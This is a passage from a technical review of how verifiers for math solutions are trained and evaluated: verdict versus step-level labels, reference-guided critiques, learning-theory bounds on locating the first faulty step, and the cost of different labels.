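| gpt-oss-20B | 83.3 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 64.9 | 37.3 |

The two gpt-oss models score almost the same on verdicts but 15 points apart on finding the first error, so a verifier's verdict score is a poor guide to whether it can locate mistakes. The Qwen model, which scores individual steps, reached 78.3 on ProcessBench, but success there doesn't guarantee success on harder material.

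Part of the gap between the columns is expected, because a solution has about nine steps on average and naming the exact step is harder than giving a verdict. A verifier that overlooks the first error but finds a real one two steps later gets no credit. Kong and colleagues also object that the first error is often a trivial slip, while the flaw that ruins the proof comes later. They therefore had experts read each proof to the end and separate fatal errors from recoverable ones.

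### Whether verdict rewards can teach location

*RL Tango* (2025) provides evidence that a verifier can learn to locate errors without step labels. It alternates between training a solver and training a verifier. The verifier writes a judgement on every step and then a final verdict, and its reward depends only on the verdict and on following this format.

In one test, the solver had to join the last letters of a list of words, a task where a program can check each step. On unseen examples, the verifier's judgements of individual steps improved along with its verdicts. When the solver stayed fixed, the improvement soon levelled off. On ProcessBench, a verifier trained from Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.9, compared with 32.6 for the instruction-tuned version of the same model without this training.

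The letter task makes this result more likely, because every step contributes a letter to the final answer and checking the steps is the obvious way to reach a verdict. The format also required a judgement on each step, which Heimdall's reward did not. StepWiser learned from step labels and averaged 60.5 on ProcessBench, but it differed from the *RL Tango* verifier in so many other ways that we can't tell from the gap in their scores how much step labels help.

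Whether the mixed-problem filter helps a verifier find errors is unknown, because none of these studies compares how well verifiers locate errors with and without it. StepWiser trained all its judges on mixed problems, *RL Tango* reweighted correct and wrong solutions instead of filtering problems, and Heimdall tested only one verifier's verdicts on its ten proofs. A first test would be to run Heimdall and its unfiltered counterpart on ProcessBench.

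### Critiques written with a reference solution

Finding an error is easier with a correct solution to compare against. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang and colleagues used this to generate training examples with a small model. They gave the model the problem, a reference solution and a solver's attempt, and asked for a numbered critique of the attempt that didn't mention the reference. They kept the critiques whose final verdict was right, trained the verifier to imitate them, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning on verdicts.

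Every verdict in two samples of 30 critiques was right, but people who checked the critiques judged 80.0% of one sample and 76.7% of the other to be accurate. The verifier may therefore have learned a false reason from about a fifth of the examples.

Yang and colleagues had the verifier write 16 critiques of each of 16 solutions and used its verdicts to weight a vote. Compared with an ordinary majority vote, this raised accuracy over five benchmarks from 55.7% to 58.2% with a 1.5-billion-parameter solver and from 61.8% to 63.0% with a 7-billion-parameter solver. A verifier trained to imitate the critiques, without the reinforcement learning, gave 55.5% and 62.2%, so imitation alone did little for the vote.

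The verifier was more useful for deciding when not to answer. Yang and colleagues gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The smaller solver averaged 0.33 points with their verifier and 0.18 with a published reward model of the same size. Both results show that the verdicts are informative, but Yang and colleagues did not measure whether the trained verifier located errors.

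*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) tested whether a verifier's comments help a solver correct its work. The verifier either accepts a solution or returns written feedback, which the solver uses to try again, for up to 20 rounds.

Before training, the verifier sometimes rejected a solution while endorsing its answer. In one case, the task was to count the triples (*a*, *b*, *c*) of whole numbers from 1 to 5 for which (*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *c*) is not divisible by 4. The solver answered 54, but the correct count is 48. The verifier gave the verdict "incorrect" and wrote that the count was not 54. It then calculated 54 itself and concluded that the answer was right. Rewarding the verdict alone would have reinforced the entire response.

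Wu and Raghunathan's training method uses two copies of the same model:

1. The student verifier reads a problem and a solution and writes feedback with a verdict.
2. The teacher also sees a reference solution. At each point in the student's text, it gives its own probabilities for the next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. A separate reward for right verdicts is added to this objective.

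The student trains on its own text, whereas Yang and colleagues' verifier was first trained to imitate finished critiques. Wu and Raghunathan tried imitation and saw no gain. After training, the student works without the reference.

On problems that Qwen3-8B solved in fewer than 20% of attempts, its success rate after the final round was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with the untrained one. On problems it had never solved in 32 attempts, the trained verifier roughly doubled the rate, to 5.5%. On the hardest questions from a science benchmark, the rate was 21.0% with the trained verifier, 2.1% with the untrained one and 1.5% without verification.

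Training on verdicts alone helped only marginally, but the comparison may understate how much it can help. On every training problem, more than 80% of the solver's first attempts failed, and on some problems all of them did. Unless the labels were balanced, a verifier could have earned most of the reward by rejecting everything. Because failures were so common, the experiment also can't show how well verdict rewards would work on mixed problems.

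In another experiment, Wu and Raghunathan replaced the verifier's verdicts with the true ones and varied only the comments. The untrained verifier's comments raised the final success rate by 5.2 percentage points over a bare statement that the solution appeared incorrect, and the trained verifier's comments raised it by another 3.2. Training therefore made the comments more useful, but not necessarily better at locating errors. The teacher has seen a full solution, so the student may learn to suggest a better method instead of finding the error. In one case, the trained verifier called a total of 140 hours incorrect and then gave 140 hours as the correct total.

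### Learning from the first faulty step

If a ten-step solution is labelled only "wrong", the first error could be in any step. Marking the first faulty step removes this uncertainty and shows that every earlier step is sound. In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) worked out how many solutions marked this way a learner needs.

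In their model, a verifier *h* reads a solution one step at a time and answers yes or no to whether the latest step follows from the problem and the steps before it. The first "no" is its location for the error. The learner chooses *h* from a finite set *H* that fits all the training examples. To have an error rate of at most *ε* with probability at least 1 − *δ*, it needs

*m* = (1/*ε*) × (ln |*H*| + ln(1/*δ*))

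examples, where naming the wrong step counts as an error. The proof is short. A verifier with an error rate above *ε* fits *m* random examples with probability at most (1 − *ε*)*ᵐ*. Multiplying by the number of verifiers bounds the chance that any bad one fits them all. With a million candidates and *ε* and *δ* both at 0.05, 337 examples are enough.

The same proof works for verdict labels, but then it only bounds the number of wrong verdicts. A verifier that matches every verdict label may still misplace the error in the flawed solutions it rejects.

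The result assumes that *H* contains a perfect verifier and that new solutions come from the same distribution as the training examples. A solver that revises its work after each rejection breaks the second assumption. Balcan and colleagues therefore also studied a stricter goal, in which the verifier must reject every faulty solution to most problems, however the solver produced it.

Their method for this goal shows when contrast does reveal where an error is. The learner receives all the correct solutions to each training problem. It copies one up to some point, then adds a step that none of them takes there. Everything before that step is sound, so the new step must be the error. The formula above then gives the number of problems needed. Two independent attempts at a mixed problem rarely share the same steps up to the error, so their labels show much less about where it is.

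This method works only if the set of possible steps is finite, each problem has few correct solutions, and the learner sees all of those solutions. If a problem has many correct solutions and the learner sees just one at random, the number of examples it needs can grow in proportion to |*H*| instead of its logarithm.

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, dropped the assumption that solutions come from a fixed distribution. Solutions arrive in any order, the verifier predicts the first faulty step, and an expert then reveals the true one. A late prediction accepts a faulty step, and an early one rejects a sound step. If both mistakes are allowed, the total can be kept to logarithmic growth in the number of candidates, |*H*|. But a verifier that must never be late can be forced to make |*H*| − 1 mistakes. With a million candidates, that is 999,999 early rejections, and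 allowing a single late prediction cuts the limit to 1,413 mistakes in total.

This theory still assumes that *H* contains a perfect verifier, and it requires an expert to mark the solutions as they arrive. If each problem has only a few correct solutions, a complete set of them can replace the expert. Neither paper analyses PPO or GRPO, so the results show what can be learned from the labels, but not what a language model will learn from them.

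### What the labels cost

The options differ in what they can teach and in who or what has to produce them.

| Label | How to produce it | What it can teach | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | A program compares final answers | Whether the answer is right | Where and why the solution fails |
| Step value | The solver finishes the solution many times from each step | Which steps lower the chance of success | Whether a step is valid |
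| First faulty step | An expert reads the solution | Where the reasoning first fails | Why it fails, and whether the error matters |
| Critique | A model compares the solution with a reference | Where and why the solution fails | Whether the critique is true |

Verdict labels take almost no extra work once the solutions exist. Step values take much more computation. StepWiser uses 16 completions per chunk, so a solution of seven chunks needs about 112. Expert marks take the most work. *Hard2Verify* took more than 500 hours for 200 solutions, or over two and a half hours each, including several rounds of review. Each critique needs a reference solution and one response from a model, so Yang and colleagues were able to train on more than 100,000 critiques.

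Cheaper alternatives to expert step labels have had mixed success. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, a model trained on automatically guessed step labels did very poorly on ProcessBench, and the best overall result came from a model with large-scale step supervision. But *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), which uses no step labels, reports gains of 8 to 14 points over a prompted language model on the same benchmark.

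Shao and colleagues reduced the need for human labelling by having models check claimed faults, which is easier than finding them. Their verifier reviewed each new proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked every review that reported a fault. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reviews that gave the lowest grade, the proof received that grade. If it confirmed no faults, the proof received full marks. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and its grades agreed well with experts' in spot checks. But if every review misses a proof's flaws, the proof enters the training data labelled as correct.
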